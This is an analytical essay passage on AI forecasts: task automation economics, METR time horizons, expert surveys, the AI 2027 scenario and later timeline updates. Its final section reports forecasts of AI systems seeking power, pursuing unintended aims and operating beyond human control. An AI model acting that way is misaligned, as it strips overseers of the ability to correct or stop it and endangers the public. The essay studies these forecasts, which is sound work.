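Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computing equipment, L_N is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters. Adding L_R to C treats a clerk and a computer as interchangeable. The value of a little more non-routine work is β · ((L_R + C) / L_N)^(1−β), which rises as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. If β is one half and cheaper computers quadruple L_R + C, an hour of non-routine work becomes worth twice as much.

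The model described the past well. Autor and colleagues used American data from 1960 to 1998 and found that it could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates from 1970 onwards.

AI can now do many of the tasks that the paper classed as non-routine. Two of its examples were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, and machines now do both. Driverless trucks began carrying goods in Texas in 2025. Language models draft legal documents. In typed consultations with actors playing patients, Google's program AMIE diagnosed more accurately than family doctors. The AI system Kosmos forms and tests hypotheses, though its interpretations are unreliable. Managing people and cleaning buildings have changed much less.

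In most of these cases AI can do the task, but it has not replaced the worker. A doctor still signs the diagnosis, and a lawyer is still responsible for the contract. The table was about replacement, so fewer of its entries have changed than AI's abilities would suggest.

The economists were also more careful than many people who cite them. They wrote that non-routine mental tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and mentioned in a footnote that developers were working on neural networks. They drew the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks on the assumption that programmers had to write explicit instructions. Training removed that requirement, because a network can learn a rule from examples even if nobody can state it. If AI can also supply non-routine work, computing equipment also belongs in the second part of the formula, added to L_N. Cheaper computing could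 then lower the value of an hour of a lawyer's work as easily as an hour of a clerk's.

Machines did not need to choose their own goals to cross the old boundary in any of these cases, so the boundary's failure is good evidence about generality and some evidence about open-endedness, but it is not evidence about self-direction.

### Two years of guesses about the time horizon

Forecasts about METR's time horizon are more precise than Simon's and can be checked much sooner. In January 2026, when the longest horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because growth seemed to have sped up.

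In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised her forecast of AI time horizons after seven weeks. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reported that the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

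METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. Taken as 40 hours, that is at the top of the range Cotra forecast in January and well below the revised guess from March. The January forecast was too low, and the March revision seems to have raised it too far.

That verdict has to take into account that METR changed its tasks. The METR *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the existing set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the old tasks could not have confirmed even Cotra's median. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and Faisal notes that METR mostly estimated how long people would take on them. More open-ended tasks probably lower a model's score, so the March guess,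 which was about tasks like the old ones, may have been closer than it looks.

Applying the error that ErnestScribbler considered possible, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turns 40 hours into a range of 17 to 92. The January forecast was slightly too high if the true figure is 17, and the March forecast was nearly right if it is 92.

Other people who follow this measure closely have guessed too high and, so far, too low. Before the middle of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that they had not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 but too slow to reach eight hours by August. Opus 4.6 passed that mark half a year later. The early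 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of developers' computing power that they could no longer expand its use quickly. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but the forecast also covers 2027.

Cotra also forecast five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by December 2026, giving each forecast roughly a one in five chance of being wrong. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's October manuscripts show that this forecast was clearly wrong. Another was organising a wedding for 100 guests, including negotiating with caterers and photographers and keeping to a budget. AI has had no comparable success at that. The forecast failed where work is easiest to check, since a proof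 can be checked line by line, whereas a good wedding depends on what the couple wanted and how the caterer behaves. One list of five is too short to establish a rule, but this pattern agrees with the test results.

### What researchers said when asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, now mainly of historical interest, was conducted in October 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. It invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined answer gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060.

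AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, a much larger gap than the 13 years by which opinion moved between surveys. Perhaps people imagine a list of separate tasks when they read "task", and a whole working life with its responsibilities and odd requests when they read "occupation". The date 2047 depends so heavily on the wording that it shouldn't be read as a considered estimate, even though thousands of experts contributed to it.

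The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a different question for its March 2025 panel report. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question had no date, so the result doesn't show that most experts doubt AGI is near, although people still quote it that way. A respondent who expected some new method to produce AGI in 2030 could still have answered "very unlikely".

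It is also hard to say whether later developments have contradicted the majority's view. Developers have since made models larger, but they have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and connected models to tools. The 76% will look too pessimistic to someone who counts those additions as current approaches, but someone who counts them as new methods can say the majority was right. The respondents also had no agreed definition of AGI. The AI Impacts and AAAI results can't contradict each other, because only the AI Impacts question included a date and only the AAAI question specified a method.

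Both surveys also came before the mathematical results of 2026. The respondents know a lot about how AI works, but a specialist in, say, image recognition may have thought about when general AI will arrive only while filling in the survey.

### An automated researcher in 2027?

Among groups with a published record, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, gives the earliest dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superhuman by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. They estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

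Naam's assessment of the same scenario is far harsher. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* implies task lengths, at 80% success, 111 times those OpenAI sees inside the company and 114 times those at Google. A factor of 111 is just under seven doublings, so horizons on real work would catch up in about two years if they doubled every 3.6 months, and in about four years if they doubled every seven months. The dispute is therefore about whether the scenario is a few months or several years late, which depends mostly on whether one measures benchmarks or daily work.

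The group has revised its dates several times since. Its main milestone used to be the "automated coder", which arrives when the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from METR's data, and part came from Kokotajlo deciding, after seeing Opus 4.6, that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

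By August the forecasters were unhappy with this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it wasn't clear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift would be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after eighteen months. This ties the forecast to real work, but the starting figure comes largely from programmers' own impressions of how much faster they are.

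The forecast dates hardly moved in August. Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They think companies are not on track to make such systems safe, and called for developers to pause or slow frontier work.

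The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that at under 4%. They took the surprise as a reason to doubt the forecasting model, but it is equally a reason to doubt the measurement. Anthropic's pace had doubled, and METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the increase. If AI caused only half of it, the same arithmetic gives 1.3 instead of 1.7. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking which is closer.

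Simpler calculations support the forecast. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending programmers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These calculations share a lot of evidence about the same companies over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

The forecast also makes an assumption about open-ended work, because one of its main ingredients is *research taste*, or skill at choosing what to investigate and how. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their model to the METR estimate, AI reached a median researcher's level of research taste by September 2026 in the typical run. AI did less well than this on METR's test-design task. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on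 this task, while models a year ago were clearly below it. If this improvement continues, the assumed date may prove only slightly early. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish.

### Later dates and lower odds

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics led him to shorten that estimate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

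The first of those dates rests on the assumption that AI research is enough like mathematics. It is similar in some ways, since a researcher can measure whether a change made training more efficient. But measuring that takes computing power and time, while checking a proof takes very little of either, and the results of many research decisions can't be measured quickly at all. Getting from AI research to every field by 2030 would be harder still, because surgeons and diplomats, for example, get feedback even more slowly.

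Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates, disagreed in a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up AI research enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He has argued that AI research is limited by computing power for experiments as well as by the number of good researchers, so a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. If that is right, the AI Futures dates are too early even for AI with excellent research taste.

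Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, about twice its author's earlier estimate. It also predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast falls to tasks that would take a person hours or days. On this view, the longest tasks a single model can handle might take a person decades, a week or an afternoon, depending on the kind of task and how often the model has to succeed.

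Companies' own forecasts are easier to check. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of being right, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong. Both companies sell AI and benefit when people expect a lot from it. But they also know what their unreleased models can do, which outside forecasters mostly don't.

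### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are often counted among the sceptics, but their essay *AI as Normal Technology* is about how technology changes the economy. They compare AI with the industrial revolution, so "normal" does not mean minor. The essay argues that a technology changes the economy through a series of steps, and that faster progress in the first step does not make the others equally fast.

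Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates this with electricity. After the principles of electromagnetism were discovered, companies had to turn them into products, and people had to adopt those products and change how they worked. For the grocery chain, a model that can explain falling sales is not much use until the records are in order, someone is responsible for acting on the explanation, and the managers trust it enough to change their orders.

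Narayanan defends this framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past. He says recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could cause such a break. He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, but he doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly.

Much of the apparent conflict with the AI Futures Project arises because the forecasts are about different things. AI that *can* do all white-collar work might exist in 2027, and most offices might still look much the same in 2028. But the exception for recursive self-improvement makes the position hard to test, because no threshold was set in advance. If AI is already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a defender could say either that the break has begun or that it hasn't.

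Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives a reason to expect the later steps to be slow. Intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, so AI succeeds in those fields first, and the remaining problems are ones where intelligence helps less. Testing a cancer drug takes years, however good the idea behind it. The Manhattan Project brought many of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, but the laboratory took 4% of the budget, while the factories for making uranium and plutonium took 80%.

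The argument is strong for drugs and bombs but weaker for Mukunda's other example, writing, where feedback is supposedly too poor for AI to improve much. Developers can sometimes create feedback where none existed. Yin and colleagues, for example, got large gains on open-ended requests by training a model on predictions of what people would prefer.

Adoption has also been faster than forecasters expected. In a set of forecasts for 2025, Cotra overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark but underestimated sales. Cotra expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion a year by December, and it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from a starting figure that was too low. Revenue shows that customers are paying, but not that they have reorganised their work, so Narayanan could accept the figure without changing his view.

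### Forecasts of self-direction

Sorted by subject, the forecasts in this section are very uneven:

| Forecast | Date or probability | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Capability, including open-ended work |
| Redwood Research: AI research fully automated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Capability, including open-ended work |
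| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Capability |
| Erdil: full automation | Median of 2040 | Capability and economic effect |
| Autor and colleagues: computers replace routine work and assist the rest | No date | Economic effect |
| Narayanan: AI spreads as earlier technologies did | No date | Economic effect |

No row in the table is about self-direction. A superhuman automated researcher would have to choose good questions, as would the one OpenAI plans, but the company could still decide what the research was for.

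A few forecasts address the question more directly. AI Impacts asked its respondents what AI systems would be like in 2043. More than four in five thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which would mean choosing their own methods. Taking actions to gain power was the only listed trait that the typical respondent gave less than an even chance. Even a system that did this might not be self-directed, since it could be seeking power to carry out an instruction.

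Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 some group of AI systems would be operating outside anyone's control, in a way that even the US military could not reverse. The forecast is about whether people could stop the systems, so it would include a system whose goal was chosen by a person, such as a trading program that copied itself across the internet and kept making money for an owner who had died.

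*AI 2027* describes AI that develops aims its makers did not intend, but it does so as part of a story, without a measure that anyone could later use to check the prediction. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in the time horizon and in revenue, but they have no similar trend for self-direction because nobody has measured it in the same way on successive models.
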